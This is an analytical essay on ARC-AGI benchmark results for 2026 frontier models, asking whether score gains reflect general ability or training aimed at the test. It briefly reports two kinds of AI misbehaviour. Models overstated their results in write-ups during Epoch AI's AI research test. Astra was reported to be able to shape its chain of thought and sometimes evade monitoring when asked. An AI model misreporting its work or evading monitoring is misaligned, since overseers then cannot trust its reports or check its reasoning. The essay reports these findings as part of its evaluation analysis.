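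Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its moves testing that idea. The designers had kept cultural knowledge out of the games so that it couldn't help, but a model's knowledge of other games could still mislead it.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The level was easy enough that this mistake did not matter. The second level required the player to match and push shapes, but the model kept using a version of its earlier theory until the attempt ended. According to the Foundation, Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 generated more possible explanations, including some correct ones, but failed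 to settle on any.

Interpretations of this kind are less reliable than scores. In May ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 had understood the mirror rule in ar25 almost at once. In June it wrote that the same model had needed 136 actions to get through that level by brute force and had never stated the rule. The two accounts may describe different runs, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what the model could do.

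Later models progressed in stages. Opus 4.8 worked out the ar25 rule by the fifth frame and finished the level in 24 actions. In dc22 it cleared three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five theories that contradicted one another. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that in July Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections and translated games into algebraic notation. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had completed in ARC Prize's tests.

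Astra's notes in September were denser and more precise. While playing s5i5, a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Each instruction gives a mechanism's colour and then its target length, so the line is a three-step plan. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or listed the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize calls this a shorthand rather than a full programming language. Still, Astra had invented a small set of operations for one game and was planning with them. Programmers have to invent such operations by hand when they design a domain-specific language.

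Astra wrote programs when ARC Prize ran it in the PRO-LONG harness, which let it execute code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared these predictions with what had happened. The models in May often hadn't made this kind of check, and kept acting on theories that the game had already contradicted.

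With the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out the rules, and otherwise fail. It had expected AI to need more exploration than people even on games it could solve.

The contrast with May overstates how much the models improved, because the failed runs used the standard harness and the 96% came from the adapter. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is more likely to repeat a mistake. Astra's 62.7% under the standard harness is better evidence that the model had improved. Astra's action count leaves out the computation between moves, so it measures how much experience Astra needed in the game but not how much thinking it did.

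### Costs and the offline contest

Astra was much more expensive than a person. The 62.7% run cost an average of about $475 per game over the 55 semi-private games, and the 99.9% run about $342. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus for each one they finished. It also estimated what the energy a brain uses would cost as electricity, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that with Astra's price is lopsided, because Astra's price also covers hardware, staff and profit. Rodionov's baseline1 cost $16 per game, about the same as a person, although only on the public set.

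Entrants to the prize contest had to use models that could run offline. According to the technical report, a small neural network called StochasticGoose won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with 12.58%. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and otherwise relied on trying many actions. It was tested on only three hidden games, so its score isn't comparable with the frontier models' results from March 2026.

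By June 2026 the leading entries used open language models, as ARC Prize reported when it awarded the contest's first interim prizes. Tufa Labs came first with The Duck, in which a model with 27 billion weights plays by writing and running Python. The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools and better when it could improvise. The third-placed entrant had built a framework that could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but his best run had all of these features switched off.

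The contest ended with a best score of 72.56%, and nobody won the grand prize. The best score was higher than Astra's 62.7% under the standard harness, but the entries faced different hidden games and their developers could design them for the benchmark. An open model on limited hardware could therefore score above 70%, at least with software that people had built for the benchmark.

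## General ability or preparation for the test

Contest entrants who build software for ARC-AGI-3 prepare for the test openly. A company can prepare a model during training, where outsiders can't see it. When a new model scores higher, there are four possible causes, and several may apply at once:

- **Memorised test items.** The model has met the test tasks before and recalls the answers.
- **Targeted training.** It has practised on ARC's public tasks or on imitations of them.
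- **Broad training.** Its developers trained it on many puzzles, games and coding problems for other reasons, and these happen to cover ARC's format.
- **General ability.** It has become better at working out unfamiliar rules, whatever form they come in.

Chollet wanted to measure general ability. This is hard to separate from broad training, since a system may become general by practising on enough different kinds of problem.

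### Why secrecy isn't enough

Keeping the test tasks private makes the answers hard to memorise, but a model can still practise on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. Software checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. They can repeat the cycle until the model has practised on millions of tasks, which leaves it much less to work out during the test.

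How well practice tasks prepare a model depends on how varied the hidden tasks are. Suppose each task's rule applies a few of 100 primitives in sequence. There are 10,000 possible two-step rules, so a million random two-step practice tasks would almost certainly include all of them. A million random three-step tasks would include about 63% of the possible rules, and a million five-step tasks only about 0.01%. Real coverage is higher than these figures, because a model that has practised one rule can often handle a similar one.

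### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of 400 tasks. This was within the rules, since ARC's designers published those tasks to show test-takers the core knowledge they would need. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much the training helped. Training on ARC tasks probably wasn't the main reason reasoning models overtook earlier ones. OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released version of o3 directly on ARC, and that version still scored 53%, compared with GPT-4o's 5%.

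Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on more of the public ARC-AGI-1 data than it first reported. According to the list of changes in the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic originally wrote that it had used only the public training set, but it had reshuffled the public training and test sets together and trained on the result. It also replaced the card's original scores, which were on the public test set, with scores on the semi-private tasks, which it hadn't trained on. Since even the company misreported its training data, outsiders are unlikely to be able to work out from scores what a model was trained on.

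ARC stores each grid as digits from 0 to 9 and displays them to people as colours. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think only the digits, and its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colours. It had almost certainly learned the colour code in training, but it could have done so from web pages and software related to ARC, so this doesn't show that Google trained it to solve the puzzles.

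ARC Prize (2025) gave this as one piece of evidence that models were overfitting both grid versions, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". Overfitting here means doing well on new examples because they closely resemble the training data, whereas the term usually means memorising training examples and then failing on new ones. In *ARC Prize 2025* the organisers repeated this conclusion and acknowledged that they couldn't measure how much the overfitting had raised scores.

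A few weeks later, Chollet sounded more certain that big labs had deliberately targeted ARC-AGI-2. In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, he predicted that models would saturate the new benchmark in "about one year", meaning that scores would get too close to the ceiling to separate the best models. He added that scores would rise fast "if big labs start directly targeting the benchmark like they did for ARC-2". A commenter quoted his post in an online discussion started by the user intenex. The quoted post gives no evidence for the claim about ARC-AGI-2, which the January report had left open.

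GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% about six months after the release. In September Chollet said progress had been about twice as fast as he had forecast. But he had also predicted that targeting the test would speed up progress, so the early date is consistent with either general ability or preparation for the test.

The companies have said less about training on games. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The harness is the software around the model, and OpenAI didn't say whether the training data included similar games. The Decoder reported in July that Anthropic hadn't explained Opus 5's large gain. Google doesn't appear to have addressed the question either. All three could use the method that works for grid puzzles, because a model can write simple games and software can check whether a player has won.

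### Comparing public and hidden scores

If a model had merely learned the public tasks, it should do much worse on the hidden ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 82 approaches to the ARC tests and found only 11 with both a public and a semi-private score. On ARC-AGI-1, the semi-private score was 10.8 points lower on average and 6.1 points lower at the median. The differences ranged from a fall of 37.8 points to a rise of 5. On ARC-AGI-2, the average fall was only 2 points. The survey gives different counts elsewhere, so these figures are approximate.

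A large fall in score from the public tasks to the hidden ones is a warning sign that a system relied on memorisation, though harder hidden tasks can also cause one. A small fall suggests that the system didn't depend on memorising the public tasks, but it doesn't rule out heavy preparation, because practice on a million imitations of the tasks would raise both scores about equally. The smaller gap on ARC-AGI-2 therefore doesn't show that developers prepared for it less.

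On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set under the standard harness. Such gaps are hard to interpret because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. Astra's 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games is clearer, because a model that knew only the 25 public games couldn't have achieved it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* says that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set and a single overall score for each of the others. Outsiders therefore can't check whether models with middling scores, such as Opus 5, succeeded mainly on hidden games that resemble public ones.

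### Hidden games and other tests

The design of ARC-AGI-3 makes targeted training harder. In the earlier grid puzzles, the hidden set was fairly similar to the public one, but the Foundation deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public games. ARC Prize reports that an entrant in the 2026 contest found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones, so the two sets seem to differ.

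But the games all share the same basic format. A model trained on thousands of home-made games in that format would have learned how to begin, even if it had never been trained on a particular rule.

The best evidence of how a model performs on a game it can't have trained on comes from before the launch. The Duke University team built its harness without access to tr87, which wasn't yet public. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game. This shows that the model could learn some new games with the right software. The harness made no difference on bp35, so the result doesn't show that the model could learn new games in general.

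Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. Its results were more mixed when Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his own unpublished set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, roughly level with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

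Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on that kind of game, though his results couldn't show what Anthropic had trained the model on. A player who states the rules before acting relies on the opening screen and on experience of similar games. Greg Kamradt, a designer of ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weaker result could be an isolated failure, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The simplest reading is that Opus 5 got somewhat better at unfamiliar games in general and much better at games like ARC's. Differences in difficulty and scoring between the benchmarks could also explain part of the contrast.

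If Astra's gain came mostly from general ability, the model should also have improved on tests that have nothing to do with ARC. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published, except for Astra's ARC score, which comes from ARC Prize's standard harness so that both models run under similar conditions:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
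| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what compiled software does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 90.4% | 91.5% |

Astra improved a great deal on several unrelated tests, which training on imitation ARC games would hardly explain. It barely improved on others, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests, where its score rose from 60.9 to 61.2. OpenAI may also have prepared Astra for some of the other tests, since it says the model had "targeted training for professional environments". Large jumps can also occur in very specialised skills. One of the biggest gains in OpenAI's list was in reading string-quartet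 scores, where Astra's result rose from 0.19 to 0.84.

To address the worry that Astra had seen its test material before, OpenAI built a benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaws dated from June to August 2026, just before the launch. Astra exploited them in 39.0% of attempts. OpenAI lists Sol at 5.5%, but explains in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns had held it back and that it reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's gain over Sol is therefore about threefold rather than sevenfold. Here too, the recent dates make it unlikely that Astra had memorised the flaws, but they don't rule out extensive training on exploiting older ones.

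ARC Prize called Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but didn't consider the model a general AI, partly because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The evidence suggests that Astra became more capable across many kinds of work, but it is still unknown how much of its ARC score came from this improvement.

### Why scores fall at each new version

The best scores have fallen sharply with each new version of ARC, and critics often take this as evidence that models learned the old version too narrowly. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether a system used program synthesis, neural networks or both. They concluded that all these methods are fundamentally weak at composition, the ability to combine several known operations into a new one.

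The survey's own figures vary more than this summary suggests, and the newest models hardly fall at all. The last two rows below come from ARC Prize and OpenAI:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | First score ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) | 40.3% | 5% | 8.1 |
| Pang (2025) | 77.1% | 26.0% | 3.0 |
| Berman (2025) | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (2025) | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 |
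| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | 96.0% | 84.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 1.04 |

Only 15 of the surveyed papers reported ARC-AGI-2 results, so the "two to three" figure is based on a small group of mostly 2025 systems. The survey acknowledges the fall is smaller for the largest models, but attributes much of this to greater spending on computation.

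Longer solutions seem to explain only part of the early drop. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the average solution grew from 1.3 steps to 2.7. If a system's chance of getting each step right stayed the same, and errors were independent, a score of 79.6% on the first version would become 0.796^(2.7/1.3), or about 62%, on the second. Berman's system scored 29.4%. The calculation is crude because it treats every task as average, but the larger, more crowded grids probably also made the new tasks harder.

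A system that has learned the kind of task in the public set and little else can still do well on hidden tasks that resemble the public ones. Testing the contest systems on hidden tasks therefore doesn't rule out overfitting as an explanation, although the survey concludes that it does.

Scores could also fall because of how designers choose the tasks, even without any narrow learning. Suppose people can solve all 100 candidate puzzles, and two equally capable models each solve 80 of them. If the designers keep only the 20 that the first model failed, its score drops from 80% to zero, although its ability hasn't changed. The second model might still solve 16 of the 20 if its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. Selection therefore lowers scores most for systems that resemble those the designers tested.

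Low first scores on a new version of ARC are partly a result of its design, because the designers select against existing methods, at least to some extent. They removed puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that brute-force search could solve. They also tried early tasks on o3 before the release, and predicted that it might score under 30% while a smart person would score over 95%. There is no published account of them rejecting a task because o3 had solved it. But their stated aim is to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they would have had little reason to release a version that existing models could already solve.

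The designers of ARC-AGI-2 were able to find tasks that lowered the scores of 2025's systems much more than people's. Vahdati and colleagues put the average person's score at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Li and colleagues' figure for the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 is 60.2%, which would mean that people's scores hardly fell at all. ARC-AGI-2 therefore exposed a real difference between people and the models of the time, but it can't show whether the cause was narrow training, weak composition or trouble with large grids.

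Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark wouldn't mean general AI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't while the benchmark remained unsolved. He is right about the first point, but the second is too strong. Astra's score depended heavily on what the harness preserved, so a capable system can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability to learn.

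Vahdati and colleagues treat the change in scores between ARC versions as the critical test of whether a system generalises. This change is most informative on the day a new version comes out, before developers can train on its format. After that, scores may recover through better reasoning or through practice on the new version. The companies had access to ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for more than a year before Opus 5 and Astra appeared.

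### A test that could separate the causes

The four causes lead to different predictions about where a model should improve:

| Cause | Published tasks | New tasks, same format | Same rules, new format | New kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | Better | No change | No change | No change |
| Targeted training | Better | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Broad training | Better | Better | Better | Better only near the training data |
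| General ability | Better | Better | Better | Better |

ARC Prize mostly publishes results for the first two columns, which aren't enough to distinguish targeted training from general ability. A better test would first fix the list of models to compare, including some finished before the ARC-AGI-3 format became public in July 2025. Designers would then write new games and choose among them using only human results, so that they couldn't select against any model. Each game would come in two forms, the usual one and a disguised one with the same rules but a different layout, symbols and controls. People would play both forms to show how much harder the disguise makes a game.

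Suppose an older model scores 10% on the usual form and 8% on the disguised one. If a newer model scores 60% and 15%, most of its improvement is specific to the format. If it scores 60% and 55%, training on ARC's format can't explain much of the gain. Every model would need a harness that preserves its reasoning. Otherwise, the test would again partly measure how well each model takes notes.

Separating broad training from general ability is harder, because outsiders don't know what the training data covered. A company could train two copies of a model, one without puzzles and games in its data, and compare them on the new games. This would be expensive at full scale, but testing smaller models would give some indication.

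ARC Prize could run a simple check on its existing grid puzzles by replacing the ten digits with ten unfamiliar symbols. The rules would stay the same, but a model could no longer rely on ARC's number and colour code. If a model's score fell sharply, it may have depended on familiar ARC data. Models may also read unusual symbols less accurately, so ARC Prize would first need to check that they could copy the new grids without mistakes.

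## Whether the ingredient was added, was never missing, or is still missing

If at least part of the rise in ARC scores reflects general ability, Chollet may have been right that language models lacked an ingredient, which developers then added. Or he may have been wrong, and ordinary networks needed only more training and better test conditions. It's also possible that models still lack something ARC doesn't measure well, such as the ability to learn from little data or to invent.

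### The case for each reading

The case that developers added something rests on the gap in ARC scores between models that were only made bigger and models that reason. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* describes a 2025 talk in which Chollet pointed out that even GPT-4.5, a vastly larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that spring, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 53%. Chollet described such reasoning as a way for a model to reprogram itself for each new task, which is close to what he had said in 2024 language models couldn't do. Writing for ARC Prize in December 2025, Knoop considered reasoning systems comparable in importance to the invention of language models, though he still thought general AI needed new ideas.

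Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, drew a similar lesson from Astra's compact notes on the ARC games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. But as far as outsiders know, Astra is a neural network that learned to write the symbols itself, which is a different design from Chollet's guided program search.

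The case that nothing was missing is strongest where a score rose while the model stayed the same. In July 2026 no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82, an ARC-AGI-3 game about copying a pattern with paint. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. Its weights had not changed, so it already had the ability that its leaderboard result suggested it lacked. An OpenAI employee later estimated that Sol would have scored about 30% on the hidden games with these settings, instead of 7.8%. Astra also came from familiar methods, at least in outline. OpenAI credits it to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

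However, nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that Astra is the same kind of network as earlier models. Commenters at the launch discussed a report by The Information about recurrent depth, a technique that moves some of the reasoning out of the written text and into the network's internal states. If Astra uses it, the architecture changed along with the training. Open models provide clearer evidence. Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights anyone can download, is a neural network that writes text, with no program-search engine attached. ARC Prize measured it at 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the reasoning models of spring 2025 had scored in the low single digits.

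These two accounts disagree partly about words. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning supplied something that pretraining alone hadn't, so in that sense Chollet was right that an ingredient was missing. But the addition was a way of training existing networks, roughly as Patel's friends had predicted in 2024, and it didn't require the hybrid machine that Chollet thought would be the hard part.

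It is harder to argue that Astra added a further ingredient, although ARC Prize called it a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 and Sol 162 on a broad index of benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise found almost no gain on its own index, where Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A new ability to learn anything should have raised these scores more. Chollet could answer that most benchmarks reward stored knowledge and skill, so such an ability would hardly raise scores on them. That may be true, but ARC would then again be almost the only evidence.

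People who think something is still missing often point to AI's dependence on training data. Vakde, who trained his 67-cent network from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, considers the benchmark unsolved as a test of data efficiency. He argues that about a thousand puzzles should be enough to learn from, because every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. His network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1, while the leading language models score 98.5%. The gap roughly indicates how much current methods depend on additional data and computation. The comparison is harsh on the small network, because it had to learn everything from those thousand puzzles, including the core knowledge that people already have. Chollet and his co-authors similarly concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that the reasoning of AI systems was still limited by what their training had covered.

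Astra also seems not to carry the notation it invents from one task to the next, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch. In Chollet's design, a growing library keeps such inventions for later tasks. But the benchmark scores each game separately and wasn't built to measure learning across games. Software could also supply the library, as Pang's did for the grid puzzles. So this may be a limit of how people currently run the models, and a fairly easy one to remove.

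### When a chain of thought is a program

Chollet guessed in December 2024 that o3 searched for programs written in ordinary language. If he was right, OpenAI had added more or less what he said was missing. But a chain of thought can look like a program even if its steps didn't produce the answer, just as a student can guess an answer and then write out steps that lead to it.

Three conditions separate the real thing from the resemblance. The text has to contain a rule that would work on other inputs. The model has to arrive at that rule by checking possibilities against the examples. And the answer has to come from following the rule. An experimenter could test the last two by interfering with the text. Take the earlier puzzle in which a coloured cell slides to the right end of the row after a 1 and to the left after a 2:

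```
Example 1     1 0 3 0 0  ->  1 0 0 0 3
Example 2     2 0 0 3 0  ->  2 3 0 0 0
New input     2 0 0 0 4  ->  ?
```

The model writes down the rule and answers 2 4 0 0 0. The experimenter then changes "left" to "right" in the rule and lets the model continue from there. If it answers 2 0 0 0 4, it is following the written rule. If it still answers 2 4 0 0 0 and doesn't mention the change, it reached the answer without using the written rule. This is possible, since Li and colleagues' transduction model predicted whole grids without stating any rule.

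The experimenter could also delete Example 2 and start again. The simplest rule that fits Example 1 is to slide the cell right, so a model that looks for rules in the examples should usually answer 2 0 0 0 4. A model that has seen the puzzle before may still answer 2 4 0 0 0.

How far anyone can run such tests depends on what the developer reveals:

| System | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
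|---|---|---|
| Models in the Schema harness | The program for each game and how well it predicts | How the model came up with it |
| Qwen3.8-27B | All the reasoning text and the weights | How the weights produce the text |
| Astra, standard harness | The notes it carries forward | The private reasoning behind each move |
| Astra, provider adapter | Its moves and visible replies | The reasoning it carries between moves |
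| o3-preview | Answers, and the number of samples and tokens | The reasoning itself |

Schema is clearly program synthesis, and readers can see this without interpreting a chain of thought. Zeng and colleagues had models write code, test it and plan with it.

Astra under the standard harness is also a fairly good case. The harness discards the private reasoning after every move, so Astra must rely on its notes to carry a plan across several moves. Outsiders can't see whether Astra tried other rules first. They can see even less with the provider adapter, because ARC Prize has no access to the reasoning that the adapter preserves. The text that a model does reveal may also be a poor record of its reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitoring when testers ask it to.

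Program synthesis is therefore well established for systems that write and run code, but only a reasonable guess for o3-preview and Astra's best runs. Open models are best for testing this guess, because experimenters can edit everything the model writes. Without such a test, anyone can redescribe a successful reasoning model as a program searcher, so the claim that program synthesis was necessary can't be disproved. Greenblatt made much the same complaint in 2024 about counting every system that runs Python as a hybrid.

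### How Chollet's position changed

Chollet changed his mind about the systems sooner than about the theory. Six months after he called language models an off-ramp from the path to general AI, he described o3 as a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In the 2025 talk, he said the turning point came in 2024, when researchers moved from fixed models to ones that adapt while they work. Also in 2025, he cut his estimate of when general AI would arrive from ten years away to five.

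Chollet still wasn't optimistic about scaling. In the same talk he noted that GPT-4.5 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 and o3 only 1–2%. He also contrasted the goals of two of AI's founders. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do tasks that people already do, while John McCarthy wanted them to solve problems that nobody had prepared them for. Chollet sides with McCarthy, and compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new. His shorter forecast therefore needn't mean that he was impressed by the work chatbots can already do.

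In March 2026, days after the release of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet gave 2030 as his estimate for general AI on the podcast Lightcone. That is five years from 2025, so the new test hadn't changed his estimate. The chapter list of Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) includes "Why Deep Learning Hits a Wall" and "Replacing neural nets with compact symbolic programs", which is what his company Ndea was attempting. If Summify's machine-written summary of the interview is right, he gave that attempt only a 10–15% chance of success, so his 2030 estimate can't have depended mainly on Ndea. He must have thought others had a good chance of getting there, quite possibly with systems built on language models, which is far from calling such models a dead end.

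Accounts of his reaction to Astra go further than his own words. The Decoder reported in September that Astra's efficiency on the games had led him to move his AGI forecast earlier. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of that story, repeats the claim but gives no new date. In the statement that a commenter quoted at the launch, he says only that progress on ARC-AGI-3 had been about twice as fast as he expected, and that the speed of progress would surprise a lot of people. He doesn't say there that he changed his AGI forecast, though being wrong by a factor of two about a benchmark would be a good reason to reconsider it.

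By December the Foundation was now describing what AI lacks as an "invention gap". Faisal reports that it is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test for this gap and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The tasks will require new ideas, not just the application of known ones.

### The charge of moving goalposts

Some people think that Chollet and the Foundation change the test whenever AI passes it. In a discussion of OpenAI's launch post, the user intenex argued that ARC was the most famous benchmark for progress towards AGI, that its designers had repeatedly made it harder, and that a model with a nearly perfect score is effectively AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", but did not say that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets this as meaning that people may one day look back on this moment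 as the start of an era. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, Brockman replied that the term was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

ARC Prize answers that it never offered the benchmark as proof of AGI. It said so when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and Chollet had said the same of the first version when o3 passed the 85% mark. He wrote at the time that general AI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A new version of ARC is an attempt to find such tasks, so his rule requires replacing a solved version.

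The record supports Chollet on what would count as AGI, even if the name ARC-AGI invites the confusion. His explanation of what AI lacks is more open to the charge. In 2024 the missing ability was assembling a new program for an unfamiliar puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 was meant to test whether a system could combine concepts it had already learned, and ARC-AGI-3 whether it could explore and find a goal without instructions. Now the missing ability is invention. Each of these was reasonable to test, but no result can refute the general claim that AI lacks something if its content changes after every success. The specific claims did fail, or at least soon stopped being true, and anyone who used them to predict what language models could do two years later would have been badly wrong.

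The Foundation has also treated low scores as better evidence than high ones. The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 was released, the benchmark's creators took the scores below 1% to show how far AI was from human adaptability. When a model reached 99.9%, they called it progress but not AGI. These two readings are consistent if passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. However, Sol's results on cd82 undermine the claim that passing is necessary, because the same weights failed or succeeded depending on what the harness kept.

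No model has quite met the Foundation's stricter standard, either. The Foundation believes a general AI should be able to solve the games under its standard harness, where the best score in December was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there and 100% with the adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The Foundation is moving on before any model has reached the ceiling under the standard harness, which would be odd if its aim were to keep AI failing.

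Huxiu argues that continuing disagreement over whether AGI has arrived shows that it hasn't, because a real arrival would end the argument. This inference is weak, because people who define AGI very differently could go on disagreeing about almost any system. According to the same commentary, OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, Chollet by learning efficiency, Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities and Anthropic by how much a system speeds up research.

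### Whether AI can invent

The autumn's proofs seem at first to close the invention gap before anyone has measured it. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities in these proofs as in ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. The team concluded that frontier AI can exhaustively work through open problems once somebody has formalised them.

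In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI and compared the results with a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

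Better models alone don't explain the mathematics. Epoch AI's test and the mathematics must also make different demands, because Sol reached only 15% on the test, yet OpenAI reports that the same model solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This old problem asks whether every network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

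| | Proving a known conjecture | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | Mathematicians, often decades ago | Epoch AI, in broad terms |
| How a model knows an idea works | It can check each step by logic | It has to run experiments and interpret them |
| What counts as success | A complete proof | A share of the human method's gain |
| Which attempts people hear about | Mostly successes | Every model tested |

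The last row matters a lot because a famous proof shows only that a model can succeed at least once, not how often it does. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, Astra solved two and no other model solved any, according to Pixel Magazine. Single attempts cost up to $300, and extra runs that didn't count towards the score cost more than $220,000. So Astra can produce new mathematics, but it failed on 97% of these problems.

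Selection works the other way in Epoch AI's test, because the human method was already known to be good. Many other human ideas had presumably failed, and a typical researcher with the same budget might have fallen well short of it. Giving several researchers the task would show how much of the missing 85% is specific to AI. The test also covers only one method and two models, so the difference between 15% and 2% shouldn't carry much weight.

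Even with those reservations, difficulty judging ideas without a reliable checker explains the results at least as well as a lack of new ideas, which doesn't fit them on its own. In mathematics, a model can discard a bad idea as soon as a step fails. In AI research, it has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a small improvement is real. The inflated write-ups suggest that both models were poor at judging whether improvements were real. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified, as he thought recent models had. If he is right, better judgement of uncertain evidence might help more than a new source of ideas.

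It is also unclear how new an idea must be. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered this bound to 240 at the start of September, and two days later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached 186. Astra's proof cites her earlier work, and a commenter thought it built directly on her method. Astra seems to have taken a known idea further than anyone had before, as a good deal of human mathematics does. Yudkowsky defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, which suggests a better test than novelty. Mathematicians could see whether a concept from an AI proof later helps them with problems that the AI never worked on. This would take years, but it would show whether the AI had found a new tool or only done an unusually long search.

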